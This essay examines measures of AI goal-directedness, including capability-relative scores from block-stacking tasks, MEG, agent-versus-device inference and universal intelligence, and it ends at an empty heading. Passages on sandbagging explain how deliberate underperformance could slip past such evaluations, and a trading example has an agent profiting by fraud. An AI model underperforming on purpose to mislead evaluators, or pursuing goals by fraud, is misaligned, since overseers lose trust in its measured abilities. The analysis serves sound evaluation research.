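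When a client accepts a settlement on a lawyer's advice, nobody learns what a court would have decided. Two lawyers can't both handle the case and compare results, and a single verdict would be weak evidence about the advice, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. Researchers could check whether an AI lawyer changes its advice when they put the same facts in a different order. If it doesn't, they have ruled out one kind of mistake, but they still don't know whether the client should settle.

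## Can an agent be more goal-directed than full use of its capabilities?

An AI lawyer that gives poor advice may lack the skill to do better, or it may have the skill and fail to use it. Everitt and colleagues designed their measure of goal-directedness to tell these cases apart by scoring an agent against its own full ability:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (full-use return − random return)

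The return is the total reward, such as the height of a tower, that an agent earns on a task, averaged over many attempts. The random return is the return of an agent that picks its actions at random. An agent scores 0 if it does as well as chance, below 0 if it does worse, and 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities. The researchers think a score above 1 would mean that someone had misjudged the agent's capabilities.

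The answer then depends on the full-use return, which nobody can observe. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing a model on the parts of a task and simulating the whole task.

### Simulating full effort

In the simplest task, a model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, with every height equally likely, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

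The researchers test how well a model can measure with a separate subtask, in which it estimates the height of one block, again with unlimited readings. They record how far its estimate is from the true height. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation starts with the block heights from one of the model's real attempts, changes each height by an error drawn from the model's subtask results, and picks the two blocks that now look tallest.

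Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.5, 8.2 and 6.0 cm tall, and the errors are −0.2, −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1 cm. The 8.2 cm block looks taller than the 8.5 cm one, so the simulation stacks it on the 9.0 cm block and records their true combined height, 17.2 cm, while the best possible tower is 17.5 cm. The average of all the simulated towers is the model's estimated full-use return.

In the other three tasks, a model has to split all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. One version gives the heights and only asks for the best split. Another also requires the model to build the towers, while the environment replaces about a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts with text from Wikipedia. In the hardest version, the model must also measure the blocks. The researchers also test how many splits a model can think of, how accurately it works out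 the height of a tower, whether it picks the best split from a list, and whether it can build a given split.

### Too few readings

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. The results were too imprecise to be sure. Several models reached full goal-directedness when they only had to name the best split.

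The shortfall came mainly from the models measuring too little, as described earlier. Every model took fewer readings per block in the larger tasks than in the subtask. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also fell short in another way. They were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers, but when they also had to choose how to split the blocks, they did no better than models that were worse at building.

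Models sometimes do worse because a conversation has grown long. To check for this, the researchers had the Gemini models work through the measuring subtasks one by one in a single conversation and then build. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation. Adding "Really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, which suggests it hadn't been fully using its abilities. Even with the added instruction, it fell well short of its simulated return.

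The missing readings reduce the stack's height surprisingly little. This table is calculated from the block heights and measurement errors for a model that averages its readings of five blocks and stacks the two that seem tallest. The scores assume that the model took five readings on the subtask.

| Readings per block | Average tower | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 15.00 cm | 0 |
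| 1 | 17.17 cm | 0.89 |
| 5 | 17.43 cm | 1.00 |
| 50 | 17.49 cm | 1.02 |
| Exact heights known | 17.50 cm | 1.03 |

Going from one reading per block to five takes 20 more steps and adds less than 3 mm. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained their models to finish tasks promptly, which could conflict with stacking blocks very precisely. A model that stops after one reading may be fully committed to building a tall tower in a reasonable time. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, partly because of ambiguities like this. They note that wanting to win a tennis match is hard to distinguish from wanting to win it within a certain number of minutes. In the block tasks, the prompt at least settles which goal counts, since it asks for the tallest possible tower and sets no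 limit on readings.

METR's Thomas Kwa called the measure "mostly saturated already" in *GDM paper*, a short post about the study. He put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%, so he doubted that these tasks could show whether a later model was more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. The table supports his view, since a model that barely measures can still score 0.89, which leaves little room on the scale to distinguish better models.

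### Have researchers tested newer models?

All eight models are now old, and to our knowledge nobody has published results on this measure for newer ones. Everitt and colleagues also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but left them out because they often invented the environment's responses. Most leading models released since then are thinking models.

Researchers have tested newer models on related measures. Arghal and colleagues ran their grid experiment on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 for "blind goal-directedness", which means pursuing a goal without enough regard for whether it is feasible or safe. The models did this in 80.8% of cases on average. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 could abandon one goal for another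 but did so in only 10 of 40 runs.

None of these results shows how much of its ability a model uses, because a model can pursue an unsafe goal carelessly or stick to one goal with little effort.

### A score of 1.15

Suppose a model would average 15.0 cm on the five-block tower by acting randomly, and the simulation estimates that it would average 17.0 cm with full use of its capabilities. The model then builds towers that average 17.3 cm, so its score is (17.3 − 15.0) ÷ (17.0 − 15.0), or 1.15. If Everitt and colleagues are right about such scores, the estimate of 17.0 cm was too low.

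Suppose that full use of the model's abilities would really give 17.5 cm, the highest average possible with five blocks. The last column shows the correct scores in that case.

| Actual return | Score with the estimate of 17.0 cm | Score with the true value of 17.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3 cm | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 17.0 cm | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 16.4 cm | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The same mistake inflates every score by a quarter, but only the 1.15 looks wrong. A model that averages 17.0 cm gets a perfect score of 1.00 while leaving a fifth of its possible gain unused. The researchers would have no reason to recheck it, because they would expect 1.00 from a model that did its best.

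An underestimate like this is more likely than an overestimate. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, because someone with better prompts or more computing power may get more out of the same model. The capability estimate is in the denominator of the goal-directedness formula, so a lower bound on capability gives an upper bound on the score. A score of 0.70 is therefore fairly good evidence that a model didn't fully use its capabilities, but a score of 1.00 is weak evidence that it did.

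Capability estimates can also be too high, which would make a model look less goal-directed than it is. This may happen when a model is good at every step but doesn't know how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. On the three tasks about splitting blocks, however, all the models needed a reminder in the prompt that their first guess might not be the best.

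Luck can push a score above 1 even if the estimate is correct. If the towers typically differ by 0.5 cm from what the simulation predicts, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of 0.09 cm, or about 0.05 on the goal-directedness scale. A score of 1.05 could easily be due to chance, but 1.15 would be more than three standard errors above 1.

The formula is least stable for agents with almost no ability. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone placed in a maze with some cheese, and suggest that taking capability into account could in theory deal with such cases. But a stone's best performance is the same as its random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero. For agents just above that level, tiny errors have a large effect on the score. If the full-use return is 15.2 cm, a model that averages 15.3 cm scores 1.5.

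### How subtasks can undersell a strong model

Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask takes less goal-directedness than the whole task, so a model will use its full ability on the subtask. They concede that this may be wrong, because a model might use more of its ability on the whole task, or working on one step might give it time to find a fixable mistake in another. They adjusted their prompts to make both less likely.

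They also argue that their results support the assumption, because if it were false, the models would have scored 1 or the length of the conversation would have explained the shortfall. This is reasonable evidence about the models that fell short, but not about a model that scores 1, because a model that held back equally on the subtask and the whole task would also score 1.

A model that takes few readings everywhere lowers its own reference point, and can therefore look fully goal-directed. The published runs give a reason to worry about this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took exactly five readings in one run of the measuring subtask. Gemini 2.0 Flash also took exactly five in two runs, one with an encouraging prompt and one with a prompt saying that nothing really mattered. Either model could have taken 50. A handful of runs can't establish a habit, but the subtask clearly measures where a model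 chooses to stop as well as how accurately it can measure. Everitt and colleagues even use the number of readings on this subtask as another sign of goal-directedness.

This hardly matters on the tower task. A model that takes five readings per block in both settings scores 1.00, but it should score 0.98 if we count 50 readings as its real ability. The error could be much larger on tasks where extra work keeps improving the result, such as searching a large program for security flaws. A model that stopped after an hour on both the subtask and the full search would get a perfect score, even if it could have found ten times as many flaws in a day.

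A model may also use a strategy that the simulation lacks. The simulation treats all blocks alike, but a model can take more readings of the blocks that affect its choice. This explanation and the remaining ones are inferences from the experiment's design, not findings. In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and then took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest. A cleverer model would take its extra readings where the choice depends on blocks of similar height. If the second and third tallest blocks are 8.4 and 8.1 cm tall, five readings of each put them in the right order 72% of the time, and 20 readings of each raise that to 87%. A model that has to estimate the height of a single block doesn't have to rank blocks, so it has less reason to keep measuring.

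The simulation has a larger flaw when a model must choose how to split the blocks. There are 15 ways to split five blocks into two towers. Five of them leave one block by itself, and ten put two blocks against three. Each block is at most 10 cm tall and any two together are at least 10 cm, so a split of two against three is always at least as good as one against four. Suppose a model can think of only ten splits. In the real task, it can choose the ten that put two blocks against three. The simulation instead generates ten at random, which will include the best one at most two thirds of the time. The model could then score above 1 even if the researchers measured each of its subtask abilities correctly. This may have helped some of the models that reached full goal-directedness on the version where they only named a split.

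Correcting errors can have the same effect. In one published run, a model planned to leave an 8.86 cm block by itself and stack the other two. After the environment disrupted one of its actions, the model recovered but then stacked the wrong pair. The shorter tower was only 5.10 cm tall, and the model finished without correcting the mistake. A stronger model might compare the finished towers with its plan and rebuild them. If it made these checks only in the full task, it would do better than the simulation, which carries the errors from each subtask through to the end.

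A model may also do badly on a subtask because the subtask is dull. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were low for repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion. They also correlated, at about 0.31 to 0.44, with another language model's assessment of the effort in the work. Two of the five models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were also among the eight that Everitt and colleagues tested. Measuring the same block repeatedly is a repetitive task, but the correlations are modest, and the eight models measured more in the isolated subtask than in the larger task. Researchers would need to count newer models' measurements to find out whether they behave differently.

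Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would be harder to detect. Kwa suggests that unexpectedly low goal-directedness on an evaluation could be a warning sign. That would work if a model held back on the full task but not on the subtasks. If it held back equally on both, it would score close to 1. If it held back only on the subtasks, it could score above 1, so a very high score may be as suspicious as a very low one.

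Better subtests would reduce all these errors. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, how researchers draw out a model's abilities matters more than which version they test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from the best performance testers can get from it. Everitt and colleagues base their simulations on typical subtask errors, which reflect something closer to average performance, but full use of a capability means best performance. They could instead require 50 readings, try several prompts and keep the best results.

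### Is 1 a maximum by definition?

One could reply that all these problems affect the estimate and not the concept, and logically this is correct. By definition, the full-use return is the highest return that any agent with the same relevant capabilities could achieve. The agent itself is one of those agents, so its true score can't exceed 1, and it can't be more than fully goal-directed in this sense.

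But the experiment calculates the return from one sensible plan, carried out with the errors the model made on the subtasks, rather than that maximum. Beating the plan may show only that a better one exists. If we count finding a good plan as a capability, we can still say we misjudged the model's capabilities, but then no list of subtasks is likely to cover everything a strong model can do.

The definition also doesn't specify which capabilities are relevant, and that choice can determine whether an agent scores above or below 1. *Position* (2025) criticizes AI evaluations more generally for treating scores as measures of capability without specifying what capability means. Everitt and colleagues mention that it is good to make money, but not by fraud. Suppose an agent that trades at random earns nothing, the best honest strategy earns $2,000, and fraud would raise that to $3,000. If the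 testers count only honest skills, an honest agent scores 1 and a fraudulent one 1.5. If they also count the ability to commit fraud, the fraudulent agent scores 1 and the honest one 0.67.

If an agent scored 1.5, the testers would technically have misjudged its capabilities, but the more important discovery would be that it had used a method they had not considered. A score well above 1 is therefore worth investigating before anyone corrects it.

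A score of 1.5 does not mean "too goal-directed", because the ratio used by Everitt and colleagues does not define an ideal level of goal-directedness. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale on which a system can have too much of a tendency. Each task has an ideal band for a trait such as risk aversion. The chance of success peaks in the middle of the band and falls to about a half at either edge, because reckless and overcautious systems both choose badly. On the scale used by Everitt and colleagues, an agent is too goal-directed if, for example, it scores 1 when its users would have preferred 0.67.

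Correcting a score of 1.15 isn't simple either. If the testers replace their estimate of 17.0 cm with the 17.3 cm that the model achieved, the score becomes exactly 1.00. The same would happen with any model that beat its estimate, however much it had held back. On the tower task, the testers know that no builder can average more than 17.5 cm with five blocks, so the model's true score must lie between 0.92 and 1.00. But for most tasks that people would want an AI to do, nobody knows the best possible result.

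## What do comparisons with an ideal agent miss?

When nobody knows the best possible result of a task, an evaluator can ask whether a goal explains the agent's actions. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict the stone's curved path and the supposed wish doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. A full description of a program that plays Go well would include a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot about how it plays.

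To turn this idea into a measurement, researchers calculate what an idealized agent with the goal would do, so any mistake in the calculation becomes a mistake in the measure.

### How to score a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses. A goal alone doesn't predict much, because agents that pursue it may differ in competence. The researchers therefore use a family of reference policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For each possible average level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so they assume nothing about the agent except how well it does.

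For a single decision, these policies have a simple form. If an action a has expected utility U(a), the policy picks it with probability

q(a) = e^(βU(a)) ÷ (the sum of e^(βU) over all available actions)

When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β rises, better actions become more likely, and a negative β favors worse ones. Suppose cheese is worth +1 to a mouse and missing it −1. With β = 0.69, the reference mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time, and with β = 2 it does so 98% of the time. The score is then

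MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log q(action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)]

For the earlier mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, β = 0.69 fits best. With that β, the average log probability of its moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so its score is the difference, 0.19.

Over several decisions, the terms are added together, and an action's utility has to include what the agent can gain later. The algorithm works backwards from the last step to find each action's value for a given β. It then compares the reference policy's expected utility with the utility the real agent achieves. It raises β if the agent's utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower, until the two match.

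MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all utilities by a nonzero constant or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged. Under a simpler method that fixes β at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would seem more goal-directed if the cheese were worth twice as much. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same top score as one that always finds it, since neither is likely to happen by accident. For evaluators who want to tell the two apart, the researchers suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

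### Four actions, two bits

MEG can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. With one decision among four actions, the maximum is log 4, or 2 bits. A random guess gives each action a probability of 1/4, and no probability can exceed 1, so knowing the goal can improve the prediction by at most a factor of four.

The table shows the scores when one action is worth 1, the other three are worth nothing, and the agent spreads its mistakes evenly.

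| How often the agent picks the best action | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 99% | 1.90 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

An agent that sees the best action at once and an agent that barely works it out in time both score 2 bits if they always pick it. Ten such decisions raise the maximum score to 20 bits for both agents. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy pursues the goal rather than acting at random, and a longer task provides more evidence. An agent that scores 20 bits on a long task is therefore not necessarily ten times as goal-directed as one that scores 2 bits on a short task.

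The ceiling is lower when several actions are equally good. If two of the four are best, the reference policy can only split its prediction between them, so even a perfect agent scores at most 1 bit. If all four are equally good, every agent scores zero.

### The windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square.

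In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a share of random moves. It scored 37.8 with no random moves, 2.4 with 10% and 0.20 with 50%. No value of β predicts the partly random agents well. The score probably drops because the reference policies make serious mistakes much more rarely than minor ones, while an agent that moves at random beside a cliff makes both equally often.

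In the second experiment, every agent was optimal, but the researchers made the goal easier by adding squares to it.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the real goal | MEG with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Scores for the real goal mostly fell as the goal became easier, although the last one rose slightly. They fell because more policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

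The last column uses an extension of MEG for cases where evaluators don't know the goal. It takes the highest score over a set of candidate goals, which here included anything a small neural network could compute from the agent's position. These scores stayed high because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it was optimizing.

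The first row also shows that the search for a goal can miss the best candidate. If the network could represent the real goal, the highest score over all candidates should have been at least 37.8, but the algorithm found only 34.3 on average. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can happen, so the algorithm's result is a lower bound.

Evaluators also have to restrict which goals they consider. If a goal can reward the actions themselves, every agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because there is always a goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about chosen features of the world, such as the position of the cheese. They also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week, so evaluators needn't look far into the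 future.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare the goal explanation with a mechanical one instead of with random choice. They start by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely, then calculate how probable the observed moves are under each hypothesis. By Bayes' rule,

probability of an agent = G ÷ (G + M)

where G is the probability of the moves if the system is an agent and M is their probability if it is a device.

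In the experiments, an object moves around a grid with four colored balloons, and the two hypotheses are that it is a device or an agent. A device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 combinations of the two and four possible moves for each, so a device could have any of about 280 trillion fixed sets of reactions. An agent heads for one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it. Both hypotheses allow for some random errors.

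| What the object does | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0% |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Almost 0% |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 99.9% |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Over 99.99% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 8% |

The inefficient object gets the higher probability of being an agent, with odds of about 98,000 to one, against 940 to one for the object that took the direct route. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it was strong evidence of a goal. The method tests whether something is an agent, and once that probability is close to 100%, a better agent can hardly score higher.

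The random walker counts as a device with 92% probability, but both hypotheses predicted its moves slightly worse than blind guessing would have, so neither explained them. Someone who saw only the 92% would think the device hypothesis had succeeded.

In the most revealing result, an object set off towards one balloon, then turned and went to another. The odds were about a trillion to one that it was a device if the reference agents had to keep a single goal, but about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent if they could change goals. The moves were the same in both calculations, so purposeful behaviour can look mechanical when the reference agents are too limited.

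### When the agent plans better than the reference

Evaluators could similarly misread a superior agent if the planner they use to predict its behaviour is too weak to find the agent's plan. They can calculate the best moves exactly in a small grid, but they have to approximate them in larger problems, and some of the agent's best moves may then look like mistakes.

In the earlier choice among four actions, the reference planner rates one action highest and the other three as equally bad. If an agent always picks the truly best action, its score depends only on how often the planner also rates that action highest.

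| How often the planner agrees with the agent | Agent's score in bits per decision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

A weaker agent that copies the planner gets the full 2 bits every time. If the better agent agrees with the planner 25% of the time, it is indistinguishable from a random one, and if it never agrees, it seems to be avoiding its goal. Riis predicted a similar score reversal for chess engines stronger than Crafty.

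The example is an inference from the formula. MacDermott et al. and Orseau et al. tested grids small enough to solve exactly, so their experiments couldn't show the problem. In practice, a strong agent would probably agree with the planner on many easy decisions and lose only part of its score. If the agent earns more than the reference policy does at any value of β, evaluators who know the goal can tell that the planner is too weak.

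### When the model leaves something out

An evaluator who compares an agent with a perfect planner will still misjudge it if the planner's model of the environment omits something the agent uses. In one grid used by Arghal and colleagues, the agent has to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal. They included the key and the door when they calculated the best moves, so the detour counted as correct. If they had left out that keys open doors, the first steps towards the key might have counted as errors. In a real computer network, an agent might take a route through a forgotten server that isn't in the evaluator's model.

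An evaluator's model of the environment can also leave out other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An evaluator whose model has no second mouse will see no reason to bluff and will count the move as a mistake. Including both mice turns the problem into a game, and the methods for solving such games quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows.

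The agent's model of the world may also differ from the evaluator's. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect ordinary patients. Doctors then use it for patients who take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Two different models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it uses, or predict which treatment it will choose.

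Bellot and colleagues prove limits on predicting an agent, but the same problem arises when measuring its goal-directedness. If the evaluator uses the first model and the AI uses the second, the AI's choice will look wrong even though it is trying to cure the patient. If the AI is the better doctor, its model may be the correct one.

The next table shows how both errors could affect four measures. MacDermott and colleagues describe one of these cases, warning that MEG may be misleadingly low if an agent pursues something evaluators didn't think to measure. The other cases are inferences from how the measures work.

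| Measure | Can the planner be too weak? | Can the model omit the agent's means? | How a better agent would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of optimal moves | Only if the search is approximate | Yes | Prone to mistakes |
| MEG | Only if the planning is approximate | Yes, though less easily if the reference policies run in the real environment | Closer to random |
| Agent or device | Only if the planning is approximate | Yes | Like a device, or like noise |
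| Return relative to full use of capabilities | Yes, because the simulation follows one plan | Yes | Above 1 |

Only the last measure, from Everitt and colleagues, scores results instead of actions, so an unexpected plan that works raises its score. Such a plan lowers the other three scores, and people could easily take a low score as a sign that the system is aimless. Orseau and colleagues' general method can use several possible environments at once, which would help if one of them included the missing means of reaching the goal.

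### Wanting cheese that isn't there

Rajcic and Søgaard object to comparing an agent with an optimal one at all. If a mouse wants cheese but there is none in the grid, every policy is equally good at finding it, so wandering at random counts as optimal. They conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. In another example, both directions lead the mouse into the same black hole, so every choice is again optimal.

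The formula already covers these cases, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero when an agent can't affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this but point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. Both points are correct. Zero is a sensible score if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, since nothing the mouse does could reveal whether it wants cheese. But a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no such desire, just as a prisoner who can't leave a locked cell may still want to.

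Their tennis example illustrates an objection that is harder to answer: the same behaviour may fit both a goal and a narrower version of it. This also happens in CliffWorld, where the agent with a four-square goal scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for a narrower one, so an evaluator who trusted the higher score would name the wrong goal.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends formal measures against the worry that ascribing a goal is only an interpretation. It argues that a measure such as MEG makes the interpretation explicit by scoring an agent relative to stated candidate goals. This makes the measure clear and repeatable, but two evaluators with different lists of candidate goals can still reach different scores for the same agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that even whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the boundary between it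 and its environment. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Arghal and colleagues respond to the weaknesses of behavioural measures by also examining what the model represents internally.

### An ideal that no agent can exceed

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) avoids both a weak planner and an incomplete model by including every environment that a computer could simulate. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives an agent π the score

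Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V is the agent's average total reward in μ, so the rewards in each environment define the agent's goal there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue would score very low despite its skill at chess, because it would fail in almost every other environment.

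The ideal agent, AIXI, considers every environment that could have produced its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It maximizes the sum by definition, so no agent can score higher.

A less intelligent agent can still do better than a more intelligent one in a particular environment. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the 13th note, an intelligent player will have learned to answer "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Such luck adds little to the player's universal score, because the same player loses money in all the simpler games where the pattern continues.

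Nobody can compute the unbeatable reference, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but not reach it in finite time. They acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *Universal Intelligence* suggests testing agents in a random sample of environments. But an agent tuned to that sample could outscore AIXI on it, so a usable test would lose the guarantee that the ideal is unbeatable.

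The score also depends on which programming language, or more formally which universal Turing machine, is used to measure the length of an environment's shortest program, and the theory doesn't settle that choice. Suppose there were only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.8. If the first environment takes one bit to describe and the second takes two, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.40. If another machine reverses the lengths, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.50.

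Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that without a restriction on the machine, the effect can be as large as the scale allows. They take the first action of an AIXI built for one machine and describe an environment that never gives any reward after that action and always gives the full reward after any other. They then choose a new machine that puts nearly all the weight, say 99.9%, on this environment. On that machine, the old AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight, as if its program were about ten bits longer.

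A similar construction can bring the score of any computable policy, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Someone who shares that objection has no reason to accept the weights, whichever machine is used to set them.

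Leike and Hutter themselves call their contrived machines unnatural, and no reasonable evaluator would pick one. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt was to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Evaluators could instead accept only machines that a trusted reference machine can simulate with a short program, but they would then have to agree on the reference machine.

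## How could goal-directedness be measured without a fixed ceiling?

A score relative to an ideal agent cannot exceed the ideal agent's score. To avoid this limit, evaluators could measure how unlikely an agent's result would be if nobody had been aiming for it. They could also count how often the agent tries again after a setback, change the task and see whether its behaviour changes to match, or repeat the task and see whether its mistakes stay the same. A useful replacement would also have to distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability.

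### Twenty bits from a million outcomes

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, then counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Every extra bit means that the share is half as large. The table shows the results for a million equally likely outcomes.

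| Outcome achieved | Share of outcomes it beats | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000th best | 50% | 1.0 bit |
| 1,000th best | 99.9% | 10.0 bits |
| Second best | 99.9998% | 18.9 bits |
| Best | 99.9999% | 19.9 bits |

The best outcome and the 1,000th best differ by only 0.1 percentage points but by ten bits on this scale, so the scale can distinguish agents whose percentages would be nearly equal.

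Evaluators don't need to know the best outcome to use the scale. They can draw outcomes at random and count how many are at least as good as the agent's. If none of a million draws is that good, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million outcomes are, and so that the agent scored at least 18.3 bits. Confirming a score of 40 bits this way would take about three trillion draws. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact values for the vast majority of real problems.

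The scale still ends at the best available outcome. In the earlier block task, there are ten ways to choose two blocks from five, so the tallest tower scores 3.3 bits, whoever builds it. The measure used by MacDermott and colleagues has the same kind of limit for a single choice. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines an AI whose only goal is that a coin won't land heads on its next flip. The AI could vaporize the coin and then harness a star to power its search for evidence that it had been tricked, but it would still score about 1 bit.

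Yudkowsky suggests a variant that could help, which ranks plans by their expected results instead of ranking outcomes. If very few plans make heads as unlikely as the AI's plan does, that plan scores far more than 1 bit. But evaluators then have to know what each plan would lead to, which they are least likely to know when the agent plans better than they do.

A score also depends on the baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be without the agent. If existing software finds the best of the million outcomes one time in eight, an agent that finds it scores 3 bits against that baseline instead of 20. Yudkowsky observes that people tend to use their own minds as the baseline, so they give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard.

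Optimisation power doesn't separate effort from ability or luck. A brilliant agent that does nothing and a hopeless one that tries its best can both get an average outcome and score 1 bit. One commenter points out that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimisation power than Einstein.

The bits don't reliably measure difficulty either. Suppose a program has to print ten million identical binary digits. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros or all ones, so a program of a few lines scores 9,999,999 bits. If the digits have to encode a pleasant song instead, far more outputs qualify and the score is lower, although the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replies that the first task only seems easy because people see the short program at once, and that someone who could only test random outputs would find it harder than the song.

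A more elaborate way to count from the bottom would be to find the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent, then subtract the length of a description of the agent's goal and beliefs. The digit-printing program would score close to zero, because it is about as short as the description of its goal. An agent that no finite program could match would have an infinite score. But finding the shortest program is impractical outside toy problems, and the score would still combine intelligence with goal-directedness.

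*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposals in search of a measure as general as Claude Shannon's measure of information. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), presents evidence that this line of research is unproductive.

### Rebuilding a tower that keeps falling

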